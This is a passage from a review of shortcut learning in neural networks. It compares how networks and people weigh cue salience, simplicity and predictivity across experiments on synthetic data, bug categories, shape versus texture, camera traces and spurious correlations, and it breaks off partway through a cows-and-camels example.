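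Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data in which they could set predictivity and salience separately. Each example belongs to one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1, and has two hidden quantities, a core cue and a shortcut cue. Each cue follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on μ when y = 1 and on −μ when y = −1. The best guess of the class from a single cue is the cue's sign, and the cue's predictivity is how often that guess is correct. A predictivity of 90% requires a μ of about 1.28, and 85% requires about 1.04. The researchers kept the core cue at 90% and gave the shortcut cue the same predictivity or less. Within each class, the two cues had a correlation of 0.6.

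The network does not see the two cues directly. It receives 100 numbers that contain both, and Hermann and colleagues varied how easily it could extract each one:

- **Amplification** multiplies a cue by a constant before spreading it across the 100 numbers. It stands for a cue that is large in magnitude or that the input repeats many times.
- **Nesting** passes a cue through one or more layers of a random network. The information is still there, but the learner has to undo the layers to recover it.

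Relying on the shortcut cue to some extent is not a mistake, because it carries information too. With predictivities of 90% and 85%, the best possible classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut cue. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with this classifier. They tested both on a grid of 900 artificial examples that covered all combinations of the cues evenly, and calculated

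reliance = (2/n) × (|Σ ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ × sign(z_c)|)

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

Here n is the number of test examples, z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core cues, and ŷ is the decision. With decisions coded as 0 or 1, reliance is 1 for a model that follows only the shortcut cue and −1 for one that follows only the core cue. For example, if a network's decisions match the shortcut cue on 90% of the grid and the core cue on 60%, its reliance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the best classifier's decisions match them on 70% and 80%, its reliance is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the network's shortcut bias is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8.

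The main experiment used a network with eight layers of ReLU units. When the cues were equally predictive, it relied more on whichever was amplified more. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut cue even when that cue was the worse predictor. In one of Hermann and colleagues' examples, the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Networks with a single hidden layer of linear units had almost no bias, but replacing the linear units with ReLU units or another common nonlinear type produced one. Networks also relied more on a cue that was easy to recover than on one that was nested more deeply.

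Some of these experiments used extreme settings. The test of depth amplified the shortcut cue 64 times as much as the core cue. In the linear rule, that would be a 4,096-fold difference in salience. But smaller differences were enough to bias a network trained on pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even though it was the worse predictor.

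They found the same pattern in photographs of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The bird itself indicated the right label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network made many more mistakes on land birds over water and waterbirds over land, far exceeding the best classifier's error rate. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey reduced these mistakes. These changes can leave the background just as predictive of the label, so predictivity alone cannot explain the network's preference.

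### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the difference between linear and nonlinear networks. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as kernel regression, in which a model predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. For a neural network, this function is the neural tangent kernel, which reflects how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. Mathematicians can break a kernel down into eigenfunctions, which are separate patterns of output that together make up what the network learns.

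For a linear network with one hidden layer, the only pattern that matters on this kind of data is a weighted sum of the cues. An approximate version of the ReLU kernel has a second pattern, which is curved. Hermann and colleagues then calculated how a slight change in one cue's scale would affect the function a network learns. A linear network is equally sensitive to both cues, whatever their scales, whereas a ReLU network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of scale and μ, the distance of each class from the midpoint.

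Salience can outweigh predictivity. By the formula, a cue with 85% predictivity matters more than one with 90% if its scale is more than about 1.24 times as large (1.28 divided by 1.04). The formula predicts the direction of the bias better than its size. The difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative, so very small changes in scale have a tiny effect. The proof also assumes that the examples in each class lie close together, which they did not in the experiments. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias inevitable in nonlinear networks, but they proved it only for an idealised network with one hidden layer.

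### Equally predictive cues and simple rules

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) studied networks in the situation that produces overshadowing, where several cues always occur together. Its method, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly people change the rule they use to sort cards. In the training pictures, every cue identified the class perfectly. For example, one class might contain only small red squares and another only large blue ellipses. The test pictures included every combination of the cues, such as a small blue ellipse, and the network's answer showed which cue it was following.

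The first set of pictures had three classes and varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network ten times each from different random starting points. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour. Two did no better than chance (33%) when the researchers scored their answers by any other cue, while the third also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These preferences were weaker, and none of the three cues fully explained the networks' success, so they had probably found another, unlabelled cue. When Scimeca and colleagues left the preferred cue out of the set of matching cues, size replaced colour and gender replaced ethnicity.

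Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order of preference to simplicity bias, which they describe as a built-in tendency of networks to encode simple functions. They define a rule's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No method can calculate this length in general, so they estimated it by finding how large a network had to be to learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters did not learn orientation to this standard.

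The estimates match the order in which networks preferred the cues. The explanation is that more of a network's possible parameter settings produce simple rules than complex ones. According to earlier theoretical work, the probability that random parameters produce a rule with complexity K is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants, so the limit falls exponentially as complexity rises. Scimeca and colleagues also tested this by training networks to use a particular cue, disturbing their parameters and retraining them on the pictures where all the cues agreed. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances. Those that had used shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the disturbances grew.

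This evidence is fairly persuasive for the coloured shapes, but Scimeca and colleagues did not estimate complexity for the faces, so they have not shown that ethnicity is a simpler cue than age. They also measured complexity with one of the three kinds of network whose preferences they wanted to explain. "Simple" may therefore partly mean "easy for this network", although the other two kinds also preferred colour. A bias towards simple cues usually helps a network, because simple rules tend to work well on new data from the same source. It becomes harmful when a distribution shift breaks the link between the simple cue and the answer.

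### Why a salient cue keeps its influence

Another explanation is that learning one cue reduces the opportunity to learn others, which Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) call gradient starvation. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, corrections to the network shrink as it gives the right label a higher probability. Once a strong cue has made the network confident in the right label for most examples, the corrections are small and it learns little about other useful cues. This closely resembles blocking, except that one cue gets ahead because it is easier to learn rather than because it came first. Hermann and colleagues point out that Pezeshki's measure of a cue's strength combines predictivity with salience, so it cannot show which of the two gave the cue its lead.

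Cross-entropy may also favour shortcuts because the error never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the weights. A linear model then moves towards the boundary with the largest margin, or distance from the nearest training examples. Aahlad Puli and colleagues (2023) argued that this preference for large margins is a main cause of shortcut learning.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, agree that margins play a part but show that shortcuts can arise without them. They start from a known property of the neural tangent kernel. Each of the kernel's eigenfunctions is a pattern with an eigenvalue, and a network trained with squared error learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63% of the error on the slower pattern remains when the network has removed 99% of the error on the faster one.

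Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for linear networks trained on data that form clusters. In the bird photographs, for example, waterbirds on water are a large cluster and waterbirds on land a small one. When the clusters' centres are about equally far from zero, patterns that match the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also keep more influence after training. If the centres lie at right angles to one another, the final weight for cluster k is

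w_k = π_k m_k / (S + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and S is the average variance within the clusters. The sign depends on the class. Suppose two clusters hold 45% of the data each and two others hold 5% each, with every m_k equal to 1. If S is 0.1, the large clusters get a weight of 0.82 and the small ones 0.33. If S is only 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. Variation within the clusters has the same effect here as the penalty in ridge regression, since it shrinks the weights that have the least data behind them.

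This result seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear networks have almost no shortcut bias, but the two studies varied different things. Hermann and colleagues changed the scale of a whole cue, which a linear network can offset with a smaller weight. Lim and colleagues changed how many examples support a pattern, and adjusting the weights can't make up for missing examples. Their linear network finds the best weights for its training data, and it relies on the shortcut because the shortcut works for most of those data. This is closer to an effect of predictivity than of salience.

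The theory strictly applies only to linear networks, but Lim and colleagues found similar results in nonlinear ones. In a small nonlinear network, the leading eigenfunctions (those with the largest eigenvalues) depended on the background of the bird photographs. In a larger one, labels based on the shortcut matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. The second result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions.

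### Variance, noise and batch size

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) also uses the kernel, and shows that, under certain conditions, its leading patterns lie close to the directions in which the inputs differ most. A cue that accounts for much of the variation between examples therefore has an early advantage, even if another cue predicts the answer better. In the paper's experiment with coloured digits, the network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant cue only later.

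Adding random noise to the pictures increased the shortcut bias, although the noise contained no information about the answer. In the model Li and colleagues use to explain this, a signal no stronger than the noise disappears from the leading directions of the data, while one twice as strong as the noise keeps about 75% of its squared alignment with its original direction. If colour is a strong signal and shape a weak one, the same noise can hide shape while leaving colour largely intact.

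Training the network on smaller batches of examples reduced the bias. To explain this, Li and colleagues treat the training examples as players in a game, each of which strengthens either a part of the network that detects the core cue or a part that detects the shortcut. In this model, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core cue. The model is a possible account of how the two parts compete, but it starts with both already formed, so it does not explain how a real network would develop them.

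### Where the explanations differ

In all these accounts, a network can favour a cue for reasons other than how well it predicts, but the accounts differ on what those reasons are. Scimeca and colleagues emphasise the length of the rule, Li and colleagues the variance of the cue, and Lim and colleagues mainly the number of examples that support it. Hermann and colleagues treat scale and ease of extraction as parts of one concept.

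Colour in a picture is a poor test of these ideas, because it is simple to detect and also changes many pixels at once. A single pixel that reveals the answer is a better test, because the rule for using it is very short but the pixel accounts for almost none of the variation between images. Hermann and colleagues cite work in which networks relied on such pixels, which suggests that variance is not the whole explanation. But size still matters. When Lim and colleagues enlarged a patch that revealed the answer in pictures of digits from one pixel to seven by seven pixels, the patch matched the network's leading eigenfunctions more closely.

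The accounts also differ on whether salience can change during learning. In the standard kernel theory, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, so a cue is as easy to learn at the end as at the beginning. Rescorla and Wagner also gave no formula for changes in salience, although they accepted that experience could alter it. Experience does alter it in animals, which are slower to learn that a tone signals something if they have already heard it repeatedly with no consequence.

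Mackintosh's theory predicts that salience can also rise with experience. Researchers have tested this by teaching animals to go by the colour of a pattern and ignore the direction of its lines, then giving them a new task with new colours and lines. The animals should learn faster if colour is still the relevant cue. Some experiments support the prediction, but Pearce and Bouton describe the evidence as contradictory.

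Networks can change in a similar way. Hermann and colleagues repeated their bird experiments with a network that had already learned to classify a large collection of photographs, and retrained only its last layer. The background still influenced its answers, but the earlier training helped the network cope better with the changes. A cue's salience to a network thus depends partly on what the network has already learned, an influence that a theory with a fixed kernel leaves out.

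## Given the same cues, do people and networks learn the same ones?

Two studies each gave people and neural networks the same categories to learn, and their results seem to conflict. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, found that both learn a simple rule first and then struggle with its exceptions. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, found that people keep classifying objects by shape even when another cue predicts the category better, whereas networks switch to the better cue. Much of the conflict arises because Rubruck and colleagues gave their networks three ready-made features, while Malhotra and colleagues gave theirs pictures.

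### A rule with two exceptions

Rubruck and colleagues asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each, so there were eight different bugs. A single feature gave the right answer for six of them. For example, round wings might mean good and double wings bad. The other two bugs shared a particular combination of body and antennae, and for them the wing rule was reversed. Participants learned by trial and error over five blocks of 48 trials, then sorted each bug twice without feedback.

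A learner with one weight per feature, like the linear models of the previous section, could not master this task, because the weight on the wings would have to be positive for six bugs and negative for the other two. Rubruck and colleagues therefore used a network with a hidden layer of 32 ReLU units. It took three numbers as input, each 1 or −1, and they updated its parameters after every trial. They trained one network for each participant, on the same sequence of bugs that the participant had seen.

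Each sequence contained 60 exceptions in 240 trials, but their timing varied. One group saw no exceptions in the first block and more in each later block, up to half the trials in the last block. A second group saw the same blocks in reverse order. A third group saw exceptions in a quarter of the trials in every block.

Accuracy on the exceptions shows when a learner is following the simple rule. Someone who guesses gets half of them right, while someone who applies the rule gets all of them wrong. With the constant mix, people averaged 44% on exceptions in the first block, which is below chance. The networks' average also fell to 44%, at about the 70th trial. (Gradient descent tends to learn the pattern that explains most of the data first.)

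Rubruck and colleagues also compared each person's answers in each block with ten strategies, including the simple rule, the rule with its exceptions and random guessing. With the constant mix, the share of people following the rule alone peaked at 47.6% in the third block, when another 25.4% had mastered the exceptions too. The table shows the shares in the final test.

| Timing of exceptions | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule only |
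|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly late | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Mostly early | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

Both people and networks did better when they saw the exceptions late and worse when they saw them early. The gap between the best and worst order was 46 percentage points for people and 22 for the networks. Seeing the exceptions late also made people more accurate on the six ordinary bugs, but the networks slightly less accurate.

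Part of the resemblance comes from fitting the model to human data. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and internal noise and kept the one whose learning curves best matched the human ones. They also fitted a lapse rate of 0.30, so the model answers at random on 30% of trials, and even a network that had mastered the task would get 15% of its answers wrong. However, late exceptions improved the networks' accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations, so this benefit does not depend on the fitting.

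The match between people and networks also depends only partly on the order of training. In an average block, the share of networks using a strategy differed from the share of people using it by 9 percentage points. When the researchers shuffled the networks between the three orders, the difference was 12 points. The true pairing gave a closer match than all 5,000 shuffles, but most of the similarity remained after shuffling.

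The harm from early exceptions may not last. Participants in that group saw no exceptions in their last training block, so they could have forgotten them by the test. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network one more block with the constant mix, the harm disappeared, but the benefit of late exceptions remained. They did not give people this extra block.

### What earlier learning leaves behind

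A second experiment, with 1,027 people and a matched network for each, tested the effect of earlier learning. Before the main task, one group learned to sort a different set of bugs by a single feature. Another learned a rule that required two features together, such as "round wings with a heart pattern, or double wings with stripes, are good". Everyone then learned the rule with exceptions, which either came mostly late or were mixed in at a constant rate.

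Rubruck and colleagues expected single-feature training to make learners neglect the other features and therefore gain more from a helpful order later. People did gain more. After single-feature training, the late exceptions raised the share of people who had mastered the task by the last block from 41.7% to 78.8%, compared with a rise from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature training. The networks also gained more after single-feature training, with accuracy on exceptions rising by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points after two-feature training. This is better evidence of similarity than the first experiment, because the researchers kept the earlier settings and fitted only new lapse rates.

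In the networks, they could measure what the earlier training had removed. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a network uses to tell the bugs apart:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the hidden layer's activity in one direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 3 if it is spread evenly over three. After single-feature training the ratio was 1.09, so the networks had almost stopped representing the other features. After two-feature training it was 2.93. When the researchers kept the hidden layer fixed and trained only the output, the benefit of late exceptions no longer depended on the kind of earlier training.

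Rubruck and colleagues did not measure brain activity, so they inferred a similar narrowing in people from reaction times. People who slowed down most when the relevant feature changed, compared with when other features changed, later gained more from seeing the exceptions late. This fits the explanation, but slower reactions only indicate what people attended to, and a person may ignore the antennae without having lost the ability to represent them.

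### Pictures with a better cue than shape

Malhotra and colleagues built figures out of 30 to 55 coloured patches, grouped into five straight segments. The segments formed a different shape for each of five categories. A second cue also identified the category. Depending on the experiment, this cue was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. In each experiment, 25 people saw 300 training figures for one second each and received feedback on their guesses.

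New figures then showed which cue each person had learned. Some figures combined the shape of one category with the second cue of another, and some had only the shape. Others had their segments scattered at random, which left only the second cue. Someone who had learned only shape would score about 20% on the scattered figures, which is chance with five categories.

When both cues were perfectly predictive, people scored between 20% and 24% on the scattered figures in the patch, segment and size experiments. They had learned the shape and nothing about the other cue, an extreme case of the overshadowing found in animals. When trained on the same kinds of figures, ResNet-50, a larger relative of the image network in the previous section, relied mostly on the other cue but usually learned something about shape too.

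Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from a fifth of the training figures by scattering their segments. Shape now identified the category in 80% of the figures, while the second cue identified it in all of them. People still relied on shape, and still scored at chance (18% to 24%) when tested on the patch, segment or size cue alone. The network came to rely almost entirely on the second cue.

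Shape was sometimes missing but never wrong, so its validity in the take-the-best sense was also 100%. The difference between 80% and 100% therefore puts shape at less of a disadvantage than it may seem. A person who went by shape and guessed on the scattered figures would be right on 84% of the training trials. With the bugs, however, each exception directly contradicted the simple rule.

Even so, a learner with a shared error would eventually abandon shape, just as it would shift from the loud tone to the faint light. ResNet-50 behaved much like this. But if a single patch has almost no salience for people, 300 trials may be far too few for the same process to visibly affect them.

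### Whole-figure colour and hints that did not help

People did use one of the other cues, the colour of the whole figure. When colour and shape were equally predictive, 13 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. When colour was more predictive, 7 of 25 relied on shape. A learner that responds to predictivity would be expected to shift in this direction, but with groups this small the change could easily be chance. Nobody switched from one cue to the other during training, and almost nobody learned both.

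To test whether people had missed the other cues because shape distracted them, Malhotra and colleagues scattered the segments in all the training figures, leaving only one useful cue, and trained a new group of ten people for each cue. Average test scores were 99% for whole-figure colour, 52% for patch size, 21% for segment colour and 17% for the single patch. People did no better than chance on the last two even without a competing shape, whereas ResNet-50 learned all four.

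Poor eyesight does not explain the failures. In a pilot study, participants saw a highlighted patch, then a blank screen, and then had to click on the same position in a second figure. They typically missed by only a quarter of a patch's width.

In a further experiment, the researchers told people which kind of cue to look for and showed them examples with the cue highlighted. They also showed each figure for three seconds and offered a larger bonus. People again learned something about patch size but stayed at chance on the single patch and the segment colour. Even when they knew where to look, they still had to learn which colour or position belonged to which category. For example, to work out the rule for segment colour, a person might have to remember five colours from each figure and compare them with those in earlier figures from the same category. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that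 this was too much for visual memory.

People also practised far less than the network, which trained repeatedly on 2,000 figures until its error stopped falling. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have switched to a cue such as patch size after much more training. But the network favoured the second cue from the first test onwards, so its longer training does not explain the difference in preference.

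### Why similar learners choose different cues

The bug experiments and the figure experiments test different stages of learning. The bugs varied in only three ways, all easy to see and name, and the network received these three features directly. It only had to learn how to combine them, and people and networks did this in similar ways. A network that receives a picture has to construct its own features from the pixels. ResNet-50 used a convenient one, the colour of a patch in a particular place, while people paid attention to the figure as a whole.

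The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether the effects of earlier learning last. Rubruck and colleagues' networks kept the effects of single-feature training when they moved on to new bugs, much as people did. Malhotra and colleagues tried to give ResNet-50 a lasting preference for shape by first training it on photographs whose textures no longer matched their contents. This made it better at using shape. But when the second cue was more predictive than shape, the network relied on the second cue, even if the researchers fixed 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last.

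The likely reason is how much information remained after the earlier training. The small networks had almost stopped representing the features they had not needed, so the output had little information about them to use. Training for shape had changed which feature ResNet-50 relied on, but its fixed layers must still have carried information about colour, size and position, because its last layer was able to use it.

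People can see a cue for a long time without using it. Rubruck and colleagues cite experiments in which participants first learned that colour was irrelevant, then completed hundreds of trials without noticing that colour now predicted the right answer every time.

### Texture against shape

Malhotra and colleagues took their altered photographs from a well-known 2019 comparison of people and networks, in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues at the University of Tübingen combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* reports that people nearly always named the shape, while four networks tended to name the texture. After the researchers retrained the networks on pictures painted in irrelevant styles, the networks relied on shape much more often. They also got better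 at recognising noisy images, which were not part of their training.

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine that texture can be thought of as shape on a fine scale. Far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than about its outline, so texture is a good candidate for a highly salient cue. Two members of the Tübingen group built a network that judged small patches of a picture separately and added up the results, ignoring how the patches were arranged. It recognised objects surprisingly well, so a network can do much of the task without using overall shape.

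Researchers usually report the results of the conflict test as a shape bias:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of pictures a network labels by shape, and n_t is the number it labels by texture. This measure became standard, but several groups have questioned it since 2025.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out three problems with the original pictures and procedure. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The textures covered the background as well as the object, which gave them more space than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

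Burgert and colleagues also argue that the cue a network follows when cues conflict may not be the one it depends on in ordinary pictures. They therefore removed one cue at a time. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and twelve networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, and this time the people chose from a list of words. The table shows how much of their original accuracy some of them kept.

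| Learner | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the performance of both people and networks the most. Training also mattered a great deal. Two versions of ResNet-50 with the same design but different training kept 28% and 62% of their accuracy. CLIP was almost as robust as people. On this evidence, a preference for texture is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

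The comparison between cues is less certain than the comparison between learners, because the changes to the pictures were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so a larger drop after the shuffle doesn't prove that local shape is the more important cue. Kriegeskorte's remark also suggests that "local shape" and "texture" may partly refer to the same fine detail.

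Burgert and colleagues found that cue use also depends on what the pictures show. ResNet-50 relied most on shape in ordinary photographs, more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. The reliance on texture is reasonable, because fields and housing areas seen from above often have a characteristic texture but no standard outline.

### Better measures of shape

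Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not identify the cues in the original conflict pictures. They asked 88 participants to name shapes and textures, and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the participants agreed with each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the conflict pictures, it was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people cannot agree on what a texture is, their choice of shape is weak evidence of what they would choose if both cues were equally clear.

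The shape bias formula ignores how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that labels 80% of pictures by shape and 20% by texture gets the same score as one that labels 8% by shape and 2% by texture, although the second gets neither right for 90% of pictures. The usual procedure also considers only a few of the labels a network could give. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not on the list, and its second is "cat", which is, the test counts its answer as "cat".

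Kim and colleagues made a new set of pictures in which either shape or texture is clear, with categories such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture. A network's score for each picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct label among all its possible labels, so second place earns 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Its texture preference is its average texture score divided by the sum of its average texture and shape scores. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, which means it handled both cues about equally well there.

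These two figures measure slightly different things. The new test presents each cue in its pure form, so it measures how well a network can use shape and texture separately. A network might use both equally well and still follow texture when the two conflict. The 2019 result therefore needs to be retested with better pictures, but Kim and colleagues have not shown that it would disappear.

A more demanding test of shape keeps the local detail the same and changes only its arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures in which both pictures are made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on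 about one pair in 81.

Scores varied widely among 86 networks, and the best came close to human performance. One network, trained on category labels, was 76% accurate on ordinary photographs but scored only 24% on the anagrams. Another of the same general type, trained on pictures with captions, was 75% accurate on photographs and scored 78% on the anagrams. A network can evidently classify photographs accurately without taking in how an object's parts are arranged, but some kinds of training produce this ability anyway.

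Doshi and colleagues also found that training on restyled pictures greatly increased shape bias on the conflict test but barely improved the anagram scores. Malhotra and colleagues used the same kind of training when they tried to give ResNet-50 a human-like preference for shape, so the network may have learned to rely less on texture without learning to see whole shapes as people do. Their result shows that the effect of this training does not last when a better cue is introduced, but a network that does well on the anagrams might behave differently.

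### Cues that people cannot see

Networks learn some cues that people could not use under any conditions. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels, such as the effects of JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. These traces can become cues because people photograph different things in different ways. In one huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

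To test whether networks use such links, Stojnić and colleagues created them deliberately. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then varied the share of each category's pictures that were compressed with its assigned setting. About 45 categories shared each setting, so compression could narrow down a picture's category but not identify it.

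As the artificial link got stronger, ResNet-50 did worse on the original test pictures and better on test pictures with the same link, so it had learned a shortcut. It also became more sensitive to traces of resizing and to the make of camera, which the researchers had not linked to the categories. The network seems to have learned to use fine pixel detail in general.

The natural link between compression and category in ImageNet is much weaker, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and similarly weak artificial links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. Still, these traces seem to do some harm in ordinary training. When Stojnić and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with random blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey, it became less sensitive to the traces, and its accuracy on sketches of the same categories rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of that gain may have come from other benefits of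 the extra variety.

Networks trained with a strong artificial link were better at telling generated images from real ones, a task that depends on the same sensitivity to fine detail.

Tiny changes to a picture, almost invisible to a person, can make a network give the wrong label, which is another sign that networks use details people miss. Researchers find these changes, called adversarial perturbations, by searching for ones that mislead a particular network. Compression traces, by contrast, are already in the pictures and can help a network during training.

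Training networks on perturbed pictures makes them more resistant to such changes. It also raises their shape bias on the conflict test, which makes them look more like people there. But Doshi and colleagues found no matching improvement on the anagrams, and Kim and colleagues found that the training did not increase the networks' use of either shape or texture. A network can therefore become less sensitive to details that people can't see without getting better at using visible cues.

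### Are the comparisons fair?

Adults in these experiments have spent decades in a world where shape is usually a good guide to what a thing is, so they may well expect the same of unfamiliar figures. Malhotra and colleagues mention studies in which intensive teaching of new categories gave very young children a preference for shape. Rubruck and colleagues cite a study in which seeing exceptions late helped adults but not children. A lack of comparable experience alone may lead a network to rely on different cues, even if it learns in the same way as people.

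Malhotra and colleagues reply that experience may explain how people acquire a preference for shape, but a good model of human vision would also have to keep that preference in a new task. Their networks did not, even after training that favoured shape. This is a fair argument against the claim that ResNet-50 already works like human vision, but a weaker one about networks in general, because the restyled pictures were a poor substitute for years of handling objects and seeing them from all sides. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) takes the more direct approach of modelling the training on human development, but it measures shape bias with the conflict pictures that Kim and colleagues criticise.

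People also have limited memory, whereas a large network can learn to sort even pictures of random static into 1,000 arbitrary categories. Whether this makes a comparison unfair depends on its purpose. A test of whether people could in principle learn the colour of a segment should allow them notes, more time and more practice. But if the question is whether people and networks solve the problem by the same process, the memory limit is part of the answer, and it may be why people settle for one cue they can take in at a glance.

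If limited memory explains the difference, a network with a similar limit should become more like people. Binz and colleagues found a similar effect in choices between two options, where penalizing networks for complexity led them to the heuristics that people used. Malhotra and colleagues did not penalize complexity in their image networks, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of limited memory from other differences between human and machine vision.

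## When is a cue spurious, and can a learner tell from its data?

Malhotra and colleagues' network ignored shape and relied on a coloured patch. The patch was the better predictor, so this was not a mistake within that experiment. It would become a mistake if conditions changed and the patch no longer matched the category. Whether a cue will fail in this way depends on why it predicted the answer.

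### Why cues predict answers

A cue may cause the answer, as smoking causes lung cancer, or result from it, as a cough results from a cold. The two may also have a common cause. For example, a hospital determines both the style of its X-ray markers and its mix of patients, so a marker can predict pneumonia although neither affects the other.

The way someone selects data can also create a correlation. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes one way to do this. Someone could randomly colour pictures of handwritten digits that have two possible labels, then keep, say, 90% of the pictures whose colour matches the label and 10% of the others. Colour would then match the label in 90% of the remaining pictures, although it was unrelated to the label before the selection.

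Researchers often describe such links with a structural equation model, which computes each variable from its direct causes plus random noise. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the rest alone. A cue is spurious if an intervention can break its link to the answer without changing how the answer comes about. If a hospital bought new markers, for example, its patients would be just as ill, but the old link between marker and illness would be gone.

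Even a real effect of the answer can be spurious in this sense. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use an example in which x₁ causes y and y causes x₂:

y = x₁ + noise, x₂ = y + noise

Here x₁ and the noise in y each have variance σ², and the noise in x₂ has variance 1. A regression that predicts y from both cues gives x₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and x₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and if it is 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. A regression on x₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both cases. If someone set x₂ to a million, the first regression's predictions would be absurd, but the second's would be as good as before.

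Arjovsky and colleagues consider almost every possible intervention on the cues, and by that standard only the direct causes of an answer are safe to rely on. In practice people expect a narrower range of changes. An animal's shape is an effect of its species, but moving the animal to a beach does not change its shape. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on which changes a learner is likely to meet.

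### Cows, camels and the ideal statistician

Arjovsky and colleagues also describe a collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Suppose that half of the training pictures show cows and half show camels. The background indicates the right animal in 95% of them, and the shape the learner detects indicates the right animal in 90%. Among pictures of the same animal, an error in one cue makes an error in the other neither more nor less likely.

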